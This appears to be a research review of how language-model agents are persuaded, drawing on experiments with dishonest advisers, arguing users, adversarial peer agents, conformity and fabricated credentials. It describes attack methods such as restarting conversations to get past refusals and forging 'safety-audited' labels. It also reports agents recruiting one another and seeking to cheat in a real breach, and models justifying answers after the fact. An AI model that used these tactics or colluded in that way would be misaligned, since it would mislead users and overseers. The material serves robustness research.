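Adding an honest adviser helped most when it spoke first. The leader was then never misled, but it adopted the wrong number in 30% of runs when the dishonest adviser spoke before the honest one. In panels with only honest advisers, the warning made the leader keep looking for a deceiver and run out of turns more often without deciding.

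With GPT-4o or o3-mini as leader, the planted wrong number never prevailed, though the interval includes true rates of up to 12%. GPT-4o still reached the correct pressure loss in only 62% of runs. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it replies. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models hold on to their initial positions more firmly. They became much more persuasive when they showed their reasoning to peers, which would also help a dishonest agent.

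### Users who argue over several turns

Unlike adversaries, users who object to an answer are sometimes right. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework named DuET-PD to test whether models resist false corrections and accept true ones. Over three turns, a simulated user tells the model that a different answer is correct, usually with a supporting appeal. The user argues for a plausible wrong answer if the model started out right, and for the correct answer if it started out wrong. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again, without adding this check to the conversation.

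The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro and the safety questions from SALAD-Bench, where each question has one safe option. The table shows how many first answers changed after three turns.

| Model | Knowledge: wrong to right | Knowledge: right to wrong | Safety: wrong to right | Safety: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
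| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Average of nine models | 93.2% | 79.3% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

On knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every correction, true or false. GPT-4o was more selective, but misleading persuasion still led it to give up about half of its correct answers. Tan and colleagues report that its accuracy across all questions fell from 55.85% to 27.32%.

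On safety questions, GPT-4o kept most of its correct answers but accepted only about a quarter of accurate corrections. Five of the seven open models gave up safe answers at a higher rate than they corrected unsafe ones. But the two rates come from different questions, and the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder for it.

Much of this movement required no argument. One of the seven approaches only stated the answer in each turn, and it led the open models to abandon 76.0% of their correct answers. Adding evidence lowered the rate slightly, to 74.0%. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 32.2% with bare assertion to 40.9% with evidence. The first turn generally had the largest effect.

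A user who fails to persuade a model can also start again in a new conversation. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, argues that a model's earlier refusals help it keep refusing, and removes them by clearing the conversation history between attempts. With eight attempts for each of 50 facts, even randomly chosen approaches got DeepSeek-Chat to give the false answer at least once on 48 of them (96%). A one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would be enough to produce that rate.

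Cai also separated successful attacks in which the model presented the falsehood as fact from those in which it merely went along with the request. Among the successes from the random approaches, the model presented the falsehood as fact in 84.7%. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the attacks, answered them and classified the results, and another model might classify the same answers differently.

Tan and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more selective about which persuasion it accepted. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. In the "resist" version, the better reply rebutted a misleading appeal. The "holistic" version, which extended earlier persuasion-balanced training, added pairs in which the better reply accepted a true correction.

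| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: wrong to right | Knowledge: right to wrong | Safety: wrong to right | Safety: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| With an instruction to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist training | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic training | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Resist training made the model reject almost everything. With holistic training, the model kept most of its correct answers on safety questions and accepted nearly as many true corrections as before. On knowledge questions, it still lost almost three quarters of its correct answers.

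One likely reason for the difference is that a model can often recognize a safe option from its wording. It can then learn to accept arguments for safe options and reject the rest without weighing the arguments. Holistic training also raised the model's first-answer accuracy on safety questions from 72.0% to 89.0%, before any user had argued with it. On knowledge questions, where the wording gives fewer clues, first-answer accuracy stayed at about 37%.

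### Models released in 2026

Most of these experiments used models from early 2025 or before. New papers often test older models too. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), for example, tests six, including GPT-4o mini. Some experiments have tested models released in 2026, but they used different designs and do not show whether a panel of newer models would withstand the attack that Amayuelas and colleagues used.

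Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave 308 clinical questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-plus and the older GPT-4o. When a specialist's diagnosis differed from the model's own and came without reasons, Sonnet 5 switched to it 14.4% of the time, GPT-4o 12.8% and Qwen3.7-plus 5.8%. On this measure, Sonnet 5 was no harder to persuade than GPT-4o.

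Explanations had a larger effect. Zhu and colleagues found that a fabricated but plausible explanation for a wrong answer overturned about 30% of initially correct decisions. When GPT-4o was initially wrong, a medical student who gave a valid explanation corrected it in 58.0% of cases, while a specialist who gave no explanation did so in 36.4%.

A persuasive agent can cause harm without being dishonest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated diagnoses of plants in photographs, each aiming to be correct. Grok-4.20-Fast revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict. Models' own accounts of why they changed may be unreliable, but an agent that seldom revises and often persuades could do much the same harm as an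 adversary.

### When the agent cannot check the claim

The leader in the pipe experiment could have caught the error by calculating the friction factor itself. Other agents can't check an answer this way. Suppose an agent can't look anything up and is 70% confident that the answer is B rather than A, the only other option. It then reads a well-constructed argument for A, the wrong answer. If it switches to A, has it reasoned badly?

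Whether an agent should switch from B to A after hearing a good argument for A depends on how often arguments of that quality accompany true claims. Suppose the agent initially gives A a probability of 30%, and honest speakers can find such an argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The argument is then four times as likely if A is true as if it is false, so the odds of A against B move from 3:7 to 12:7. The agent should now give A a probability of 63%, which makes switching reasonable even if A turns out to be false.

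Now suppose half of all speakers are dishonest and can argue equally well for any claim. An argument this good will appear for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so the probability of A rises only from 30% to 39%. The agent should keep B, but with less confidence. In this example, it should switch to A only if fewer than one speaker in five is dishonest.

The philosopher Ari Deller makes a similar argument about human readers in "The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI". As the commentary *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* explains it, Deller expects language models to produce so many persuasive but bad arguments that persuasiveness no longer indicates a good one. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop treating something as evidence for a claim but not a reason to think the claim false. The share of bad arguments has to be large for this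 to apply, since the possibility of being misled has always existed.

Best-of-N selection makes it harder for the target agent to judge an argument. When a persuader writes several drafts and sends the most convincing one, that draft will look strong whether or not its conclusion is true. A target agent that treats it as a first draft will overrate it.

By this standard, some of the yielding in these experiments was clearly a mistake. The pipe leader had been warned about its adviser and could do the calculation, so it had little reason to trust the wrong number. Llama-3.1-8B's yielding is harder to judge. It initially answered 37.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the simulated user argued for the truth whenever the model was wrong. A model that always yielded would therefore have scored 62.6% in that test, compared with 37.4% for one that never did. A model with such low accuracy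 has reason to defer to a user who may know more.

On the safety questions, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B was right 72.0% of the time at first, so always giving way would have cut its score to 28.0%. Yet it abandoned 94.2% of its correct answers. It deferred as readily as it had on the other set of questions, where deferring was a sensible policy, and showed little sign of adjusting to how often its first answers were right.

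Models may also judge arguments by the wrong features. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of arguments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds. The models gave less weight to novelty and emotional engagement, and more to overlap with the topic and signs of credibility, both of which a dishonest speaker can easily produce.

Some evidence of reliability deserves weight even when the agent can't check it. Zhu and colleagues told Sonnet 5 in the prompt that a doctor had been right in all nine previous cases. The model then corrected 69.5% of its own errors, up from 32.2% when given no record, but also abandoned 11.1% of its correct answers, up from 1.6%. Following the doctor more often is reasonable if the record is genuine, but Sonnet 5 never saw the nine cases, and an invented record would have had the same effect.

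An agent can respond to persuasion by keeping or changing its answer, lowering its confidence, asking for a source or leaving the question open, but a multiple-choice test records only the option it picks. Zhu and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating. When clinicians gave GPT-4o an answer without an explanation, the model's average confidence was about 90 out of 100 in its wrong decisions and between 91 and 92 in its correct ones. With ratings this close, a doctor would have had almost no indication of which decisions to check.

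## Pressure from numbers, apparent competence and long arguments

An agent that rejects a false claim from one adversary may accept it when others repeat it. Ko and colleagues measured this with their representative agent and its five peers.

The questions came from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro supplied 1,400 academic questions with ten options each. BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied questions about gender, race and ethnicity in two forms: an ambiguous one, where the text does not contain the answer and the right choice is "unknown", and one where the text makes the answer clear. MetaTool supplied questions about whether a request needs an external tool and which of ten tools would suit it.

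Six models released in 2024 or early 2025 each served as the representative. The main experiment varied the number of adversaries, which all ran on the same model as the representative and argued for the same wrong option.

### When the adversaries become a majority

The table shows the representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro in percent, combining four subject groups in proportion to their number of questions.

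| Adversaries among the five peers | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma3 12B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.1 | 46.6 | 41.6 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| 1 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 56.8 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 23.1 | 38.6 | 48.8 | 39.4 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 35.6 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 15.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

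The first two adversaries together lowered each model's score by at most 4.4 points, and the third lowered it by a further 5.7 to 14.5 points. Each new adversary also replaces an honest peer, so the right answer can lose a supporter when the wrong one gains one. Honest peers are often wrong as well on questions this hard.

The results on the ambiguous BBQ questions are easier to interpret because honest peers nearly always answer them correctly. A representative that simply copied the majority would score close to 100% with two adversaries and close to zero with three. On the gender questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 99.0% with two adversaries, 93.7% with three, 56.5% with four and 7.4% with five. With three adversaries, it usually sided with the two honest peers, so it was doing more than counting. Gemma3 12B scored 95.2%, 81.0%, 35.3% and 0% with two, three, four and five adversaries, although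 it answered 95.6% of these questions correctly when it worked alone. Against five adversaries, its accuracy stayed below 10% on every BBQ and MMLU-Pro category.

Models generally held out better against five adversaries when the text made the answer clear. GPT-4o, for example, got 38.8% of the clear gender questions right, compared with 16.7% of the ambiguous ones. But even on clear questions, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 83.4% with no adversaries to 65.1% with only two. One possible reason is that a model trained to avoid stereotypes may readily accept that the text gives too little information, which is the adversaries' answer in three of the four examples Ko and colleagues print from the clear questions.

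In one of these examples, a witness reports that a fight began when a bartender refused to serve a man, who then threw a bottle at the bartender's head. Asked who started the fight, Qwen2.5 14B replied that nobody could tell. Its explanation cited "the majority of the responses", though a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

Ko and colleagues also tested o4-mini, a reasoning model, as the representative, with GPT-4o writing the adversaries' arguments. In the main experiment, GPT-4o had been the representative against the same kind of adversaries. On race and ethnicity questions where the text made the answer clear, o4-mini scored 71.7% against five adversaries and GPT-4o scored 51.6%. On the ambiguous questions, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o against three adversaries (66.8% versus 88.2%) and only slightly better against five (27.8% versus 23.7%). Reasoning seems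 to have helped most when the model could check the peers' claims against the text.

It is difficult to call all this conformity, for two reasons. First, the representative was told to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, in other instructions, to integrate their views. A model that follows those instructions literally will report the peers' answer when all five agree. Second, each adversary gave an argument as well as a vote, so five adversaries supplied five arguments for the wrong answer. The main experiment had no condition in which peers gave answers without reasons.

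### Seven peers who give no reasons

In an experiment published in September 2026, Soffer and colleagues tested whether models conform to peers who give no arguments. A model first answers a question alone, and only questions it answers correctly go on to the second stage. There, a new conversation shows the model seven peers' answers and then repeats the question. Each peer gives only a letter, and the prompt does not ask the model to take the peers' answers into account. The conformity rate is the share of second-stage trials in which the model adopts the peers' letter.

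The researchers tested twelve open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles, MMLU-Pro and Asch's line judgement, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. They ran 100 trials per task on each model.

Models adopted the peers' wrong letter in 13.3% of trials on average, well below the rate of about a third in Asch's experiments. Across all the conditions in the study, they switched to a different wrong option in only 4.4% of trials, so the peers' letter influenced their answers. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

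Those other models include Gemma3 12B and both Qwen models that Ko and colleagues tested. All three were far harder to sway here than when five peers argued for the wrong answer. The two experiments also used different prompts and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. But the comparison makes it unlikely that the number of opponents alone drove Gemma3 12B to almost zero.

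Models conformed most on the hardest tasks. Even Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models in the study, followed its peers in more than 32% of MMLU-Pro trials. On the line task, models with up to 4 billion parameters answered correctly 48% of the time when alone, while those with 27 billion or more did so 96% of the time. The five models that exceeded Asch's rate on that task all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Soffer and colleagues conclude that size matters because larger models can solve more of the questions. Size by itself did not significantly predict a model's average conformity, although twelve models are too few to rule out a link.

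Hard questions also make the measure less reliable. A model that can't work out the answer will sometimes choose the right letter by luck and qualify for the second stage. If it then changes its answer, it is only replacing a guess, and it might have done the same if the researchers had reworded the question. The experiment has no reflection control, which would have shown how often this happens.

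When the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The peers were always wrong, so we can't tell from this result whether reasoning made the models better at recognizing wrong answers or just less likely to follow their peers. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning also made models less willing to accept the majority's answer when it was correct.

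### One ally and several

In Asch's experiments, one partner who gave the right answer prevented most of the participants' errors. Soffer and colleagues replaced some of the seven wrong peers with correct ones. The table shows conformity rates, averaged over eight tasks, when the models answered without explaining their reasoning.

| Model size | No allies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
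| Up to 4 billion parameters (2 models) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion (6 models) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 to 72 billion (4 models) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models conformed slightly less with each additional ally. Smaller models' conformity hardly changed until the allies approached a majority of four out of the seven.

Ignoring a single ally is not obviously a mistake. If the peers are equally reliable and give answers without reasons, one vote for the right answer cancels only one vote for the wrong one, so six wrong votes still outweigh it. The partner in Asch's experiments may have helped people mainly by making it less awkward to disagree, which would not matter to a program that feels no awkwardness.

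But vote counting can't explain why five of the twelve models conformed more often with an ally than without one. The largest increase was 9.6 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B. When the models reasoned before answering, no model's conformity rate rose by more than 1.2 points with an ally.

### How sure the agent was beforehand

The link between difficulty and conformity suggests that an agent's own uncertainty matters. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured it from the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The model computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

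P(option) = exp(z of that option) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all options)

The researchers call the probability of the agent's own answer its self-confidence. They call the probability it gave to the peer's answer, before the peer spoke, its perceived confidence in the peer. The second term is slightly misleading, because it measures how plausible the agent already found that answer, and the peer never states its own confidence.

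Suppose an agent facing the price question gives a probability of 48% to B, 42% to A, 8% to C and 2% to D, and so answers B. A peer that answers A must overcome a 6-point gap to change the agent's answer, compared with 46 points for a peer that answers D.

Cho and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini with one peer and six question sets, three factual and three on opinions or social situations. When the peer named the agent's second choice, the agent changed its answer 48% of the time. The rate was 33% when the peer's answer was drawn at random from the agent's own probabilities and 29% when it was the option the agent considered least likely. When the peer agreed with the agent, the agent still changed its answer 3% of the time, which is a rough estimate of how often answers change for reasons other than disagreement.

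Agents changed their answers most often when they were unsure and already found the peer's answer plausible. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that are easy for most models, only 9% of answers changed even when the peer gave the agent's second choice. An adversary would therefore be most likely to mislead an agent with a wrong answer that the agent had nearly chosen itself.

### Counting heads or weighing reasons

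In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues gave the agent several peers. Some agreed with its answer and the rest backed its second choice. The researchers then varied how the prompt presented the same opinions. The table covers three of the five formats, for factual questions only.

| How the prompt presents the peers | Answers changed | Correlation with the balance of support |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage choosing each answer | 22% | −0.37 |
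| Each peer's answer, one by one | 21% | −0.14 |
| Each peer's answer with its reasons | 30% | −0.07 |

The balance of support is the number of peers who agree with the agent minus the number who disagree. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear link between more support and fewer changes, and zero would mean no linear link. The agent was most responsive to the balance when given percentages. When peers gave reasons, the agent changed its answer more often, but the balance barely predicted when. On opinion questions, adding reasons raised the rate of change only from 28% to 30%.

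That result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Ko and colleagues. Their peers also gave reasons, but their representatives still responded strongly to the number of adversaries. The instruction to integrate the peers' opinions may account for the difference. GPT-4o mini also changed its answer more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first, even though the opinions were identical in both orders.

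Cho and colleagues then combined these effects in panels of five agents answering questions on which the model was uncertain. In one version, each agent read that its peers had graduate degrees, saw their reasons, and saw disagreeing answers before agreeing ones. In another, each agent read that its peers had high-school diplomas, saw no reasons, and saw agreeing answers first. The researchers counted a panel as correct only if all five agents chose the right answer.

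| Condition on MMLU-Pro | Agents changing their answer | Panels that agreed unanimously | Panels unanimous and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step, no peers | n/a | 28% | 23% |
| Features that increase influence | 63% | 54% | 29% |
| Features that reduce influence | 36% | 69% | 16% |

More panels were correct when influence was higher, perhaps because the reasons contained useful working. But agreement is much better evidence of a correct answer when agents reach it separately. Unanimous panels were right about 82% of the time (23 divided by 28) when agents reasoned alone, about 54% after they exchanged messages under the high-influence conditions, and about 23% after they did so under the low-influence conditions. A system prompt telling agents to be agreeable or stubborn had no effect on how often they changed their answers to these questions.

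### Stronger models and impressive labels

Ko and colleagues changed the model behind the adversaries without telling the representative which model's text it was reading, so any effect had to come through that text. The table shows the representative's accuracy against three adversaries.

| Representative and task | Qwen2.5 7B as adversary | Qwen2.5 14B as adversary | GPT-4o as adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
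| Qwen2.5 7B, BBQ | 75.0% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 29.9% | 22.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, whether a tool is needed | 46.4% | 28.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BBQ | 78.9% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 37.4% | 31.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, whether a tool is needed | 39.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The larger Qwen adversary lowered accuracy more than the smaller one in every row. With only one adversary, the difference was slight. Replacing the 7B adversary with the 14B one lowered the 7B representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 38.8% to 37.6%.

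Competence can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o was more accurate than Qwen2.5 14B when each answered MMLU-Pro alone, yet it misled the Qwen representatives on those questions less than copies of Qwen did. Gemma3 12B was also more vulnerable to copies of itself, scoring 76.3% on BBQ against them and 85.6% against GPT-4o. Ko and colleagues suggest that related models share a style that makes their arguments more convincing to one another. Related models may also be swayed by the same wrong arguments, which would fit the finding about second choices.

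In experiments by Cho and colleagues, explicit claims about a peer's competence had a modest effect on how often a model changed its answer. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 51% of the time when the peer was described as having a graduate degree and 46% when the peer was described as having a high-school diploma. The rate was 55% for a peer described as an expert in the question's field and 48% for an expert in another field. That gap was much wider on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 72% and 46%. None of the descriptions included how often the peer had been right.

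### Labels that put a peer in the same group

Soffer and colleagues also tested labels that had little or nothing to do with competence. They told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each of the seven wrong peers as a member of that group or a different one. Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

| Label | Peers in the model's own group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
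| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colours were arbitrary, and swapping them barely changed the results, but they produced the widest gap. The same pattern is stronger in people. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another.

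The model-family result is harder to interpret than the colour result because the other family was always GPT, and the models may have been discounting that name in particular. If they were treating family as a sign of reliability, they should probably have given agreement from their own family less weight, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

Labels also changed the effect of an ally. When six AI peers gave the wrong answer and one human gave the right one, the model's conformity to the wrong answer rose to 20.0%, from 17.4% with seven AI peers. The p-value for this difference is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and no correction was made for the large number of comparisons.

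Labels indicating good behaviour had a stronger effect. The researchers described some peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others as lacking that credential. When the prompt left out whether the model itself had the credential, the model followed a wrong majority in 19.6% of trials if the majority had it and in 6.2% if the majority did not. The highest rate in the study, 35.8%, came when the model and the majority had the credential and the lone correct ally did not. Any peer that can write its own description could claim such a credential, and the model would have no way to check.

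Soffer and colleagues report that reasoning before answering removed most of the group effects. The differences compared with unlabelled peers were small, but the models still followed their own group significantly more often than the other group (8.1% of trials versus 5.6%).

### Longer arguments

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of argument length with one adversary among the five peers. Qwen2.5 14B wrote about 50 words on average when asked for one sentence and about 250 when asked for three paragraphs.

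Longer arguments reduced accuracy most clearly on BBQ questions whose text gave the answer. With Qwen2.5 14B in every role, accuracy fell steadily from 81.4% to 71.9% on the gender questions as the argument grew, and from 91.4% to 81.2% on the race and ethnicity questions. Ko and colleagues compare the effect of one long argument to that of extra adversaries. The comparison is reasonable for these questions, since two adversaries with short arguments had lowered accuracy on the gender questions to 65.1%.

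It does not hold elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, lengthening the adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5 14B and 1.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the larger model's accuracy barely changed. Again, the difference may depend on which wrong answer the adversary defends. An adversary arguing that a text leaves room for doubt can use more words to raise more doubts, but one arguing about an engineering problem still has to reach a wrong result.

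The experiment can't separate the effect of an argument's length from the effect of the extra points a longer argument contains. That would require arguments padded with text that adds nothing, and Hao and colleagues' results with generic text suggest that models would vary in how they respond to such padding.

### Credibility, logic and emotion

To test style, Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to present themselves as experienced experts, to support their answer with data and references, or to use vivid, emotional language. They compared each style with three adversaries given no instruction about style.

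None of the styles made the adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and its accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ questions. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B in all four subject groups of MMLU-Pro. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on BBQ questions where the text made the answer clear.

Ko and colleagues suggest that a model's better grasp of social cues may also make it easier to sway, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for that. The adversaries without a style instruction were not a neutral baseline, because their prompts already invited fake authority and fictional sources and asked for a confident, logical tone. The style instructions may have added little, so a small difference between adversaries with and without them does not mean that credibility and logic have little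 influence.

### Agents recruiting one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident outside these experiments, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board took part. The agents recruited one another. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received tasks that traced back to it. Agents also used words such as "veto" and "stop" to coordinate, and some warned newcomers away from information they believed would disqualify them. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for "the collective". These records show agents directing one another's work, but they can't show how many joined because others had.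 Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, and there was no matched group without the board for comparison.

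## How a peer's message changes an answer, and what this does to the group

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra et al., 2026) investigates when an agent swayed by its peers changes its answer, and which part of a message causes the change. Counting changed answers shows only how often this happens. The study used three open-weight models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter.

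Three copies of one model debated each question for three rounds. Agents change many answers even without a peer, so the researchers added a control of the same length in which agents reflected alone.

The questions came from MAD Bench, a set of 2,400 that the team assembled for this purpose. A third test knowledge and reasoning, a third concern values and moral judgement, and a third concern safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, can only show whether an agent changed its answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and the team documents no independent human check of their labels. Almost all of these 610 concern values or safety, so the labels behind the knowledge results are more reliable.

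### The answer often changes before the agent writes anything

Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent changed its answer, cut off the reasoning at various points before the new answer, and made the agent answer immediately. At the earliest point, the agent had read its peers' messages but written nothing. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the new answer in the original response.

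| Model | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

The difference between debate and reflection remained when the researchers compared them on the same questions. It was 41 points for Qwen, 16 for Llama and 36 for Gemma. Forcing agents to answer early doesn't seem to make them switch by itself, because agents that kept their answer also gave it 97% to 99% of the time when forced to answer at the start.

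The comparison favours debate in one respect. A debating agent can switch to an answer that a peer has just stated and defended, whereas an agent reflecting alone has to find a new answer itself and may need to write for a while before it does. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this extra work.

With Qwen, the researchers also replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text before forcing an answer. Neutral filler left a gap of 47 points between debate and reflection. Reasoning that the model had written for a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to 4.6, mostly because the reflecting agents' match rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. The debating agents' rate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the early commitment had vanished. It is unclear why unrelated reasoning would bring a reflecting agent closer to its eventual answer, but perhaps it weakens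 the influence of its previous answer.

### Is the written reasoning genuine?

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model settles on it before writing its reasoning. If a debating agent's new answer is pre-committed, the reasoning it then writes can't be what first led it there, so the explanation in the transcript is weak evidence of why the agent changed its answer.

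Models can also justify decisions that were imposed from outside. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal states to flip their decisions about whether to use a tool. In their written reasoning, the models often justified the flipped decision instead of resisting it.

But an early match doesn't prove that the later reasoning was empty. The forced answer shows only which option the agent favors, so an agent that gives A 40% and B 35% looks the same as one that is certain of A. The less certain agent might still have changed its answer while writing out its reasoning. The agent may also have followed a sound argument as it read. In the price example, an agent that has just read that 100 rises to 120 and falls to 96 can accept B without repeating the calculation.

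Early commitment also occurs without peers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answer before they had finished reasoning. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, these forced answers often matched the final ones from the beginning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, they started near chance and improved as the models reasoned. Passages in which a model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost exclusively in responses where its internal confidence shifted a lot. At least some written reasoning therefore contributes to the answer. In a third to a half of the debate-induced changes that Batra and colleagues studied, the new answer was not yet ahead when the agent began to write.

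### Why an argument moves an agent more than a bare answer

To compare the parts of a message, Batra and colleagues used a measure called the adoption margin:

adoption margin = ln P(peer's answer) − ln P(agent's own answer)

P is the probability the model assigns to an option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin is negative when the agent's own answer has the higher probability, zero when the two probabilities are equal, and positive when the peer's answer has the higher probability.

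Suppose an agent answers B to the price question, giving B a probability of 60% and A 15%. The odds of A against B are 1 to 4, and the margin is ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.39. If a message adds 0.59 to the margin, it multiplies those odds by e^0.59, or about 1.8.

The researchers showed agents three versions of their peers' messages and compared each with showing no message. The table gives the average shifts for Qwen3.5-9B and applies them to this example.

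| What the agent reads | Shift in margin | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| The final answers only | +0.59 | 0.45 to 1 |
| The reasoning, without the final-answer line | +1.31 | 0.93 to 1 |
| The full messages | +1.95 | 1.76 to 1 |

With these shifts, the bare answer makes the agent less sure of B, the reasoning brings A almost level with B, and only the full message makes the agent switch to A. Reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined effect of the first two versions (1.31/(0.59 + 1.31)). This share was 60% for Gemma across all questions, and between 66% and 70% for all three models on values questions.

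This is likely because an agent learns only the peer's choice from a bare answer, whereas reasoning can supply a step the agent missed or make a wrong option look plausible. However, the researchers removed only the final-answer line, so the remaining text could still state or imply the answer. The 69% therefore probably includes some of the answer's own influence.

In Qwen, the effect of the full message was roughly the sum of the separate effects of its two parts. It was larger than that sum in Llama and smaller in Gemma. Gemma was also much easier to move, with an average shift of 5.23 from full messages.

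These effects could compound over several rounds. When an agent changes its answer after reading its peers' messages and then writes a justification, the other agents have another argument to read in the next round, even if that justification played no part in the agent's decision.

### Track record, status and the agent's own words

Next, the researchers described the peer in the prompt as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how much each contrast shifted the adoption margin.

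| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary member of the public to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| From poor record to strong record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

A peer's track record mattered more than its status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A record of right answers on similar questions is more direct evidence than a title, but the agents could not check it, just as Sonnet 5 could not check the doctor's record that Zhu and colleagues gave it.

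Models gave much more weight to a response when it was labelled as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on the agent's previous response and a disagreeing peer's response without changing the text. Labelling a response as the agent's own shifted the margin towards that response's answer by 0.75 in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1 to 3.7. Changing the response's position in the prompt shifted the margin by at most about 0.03.

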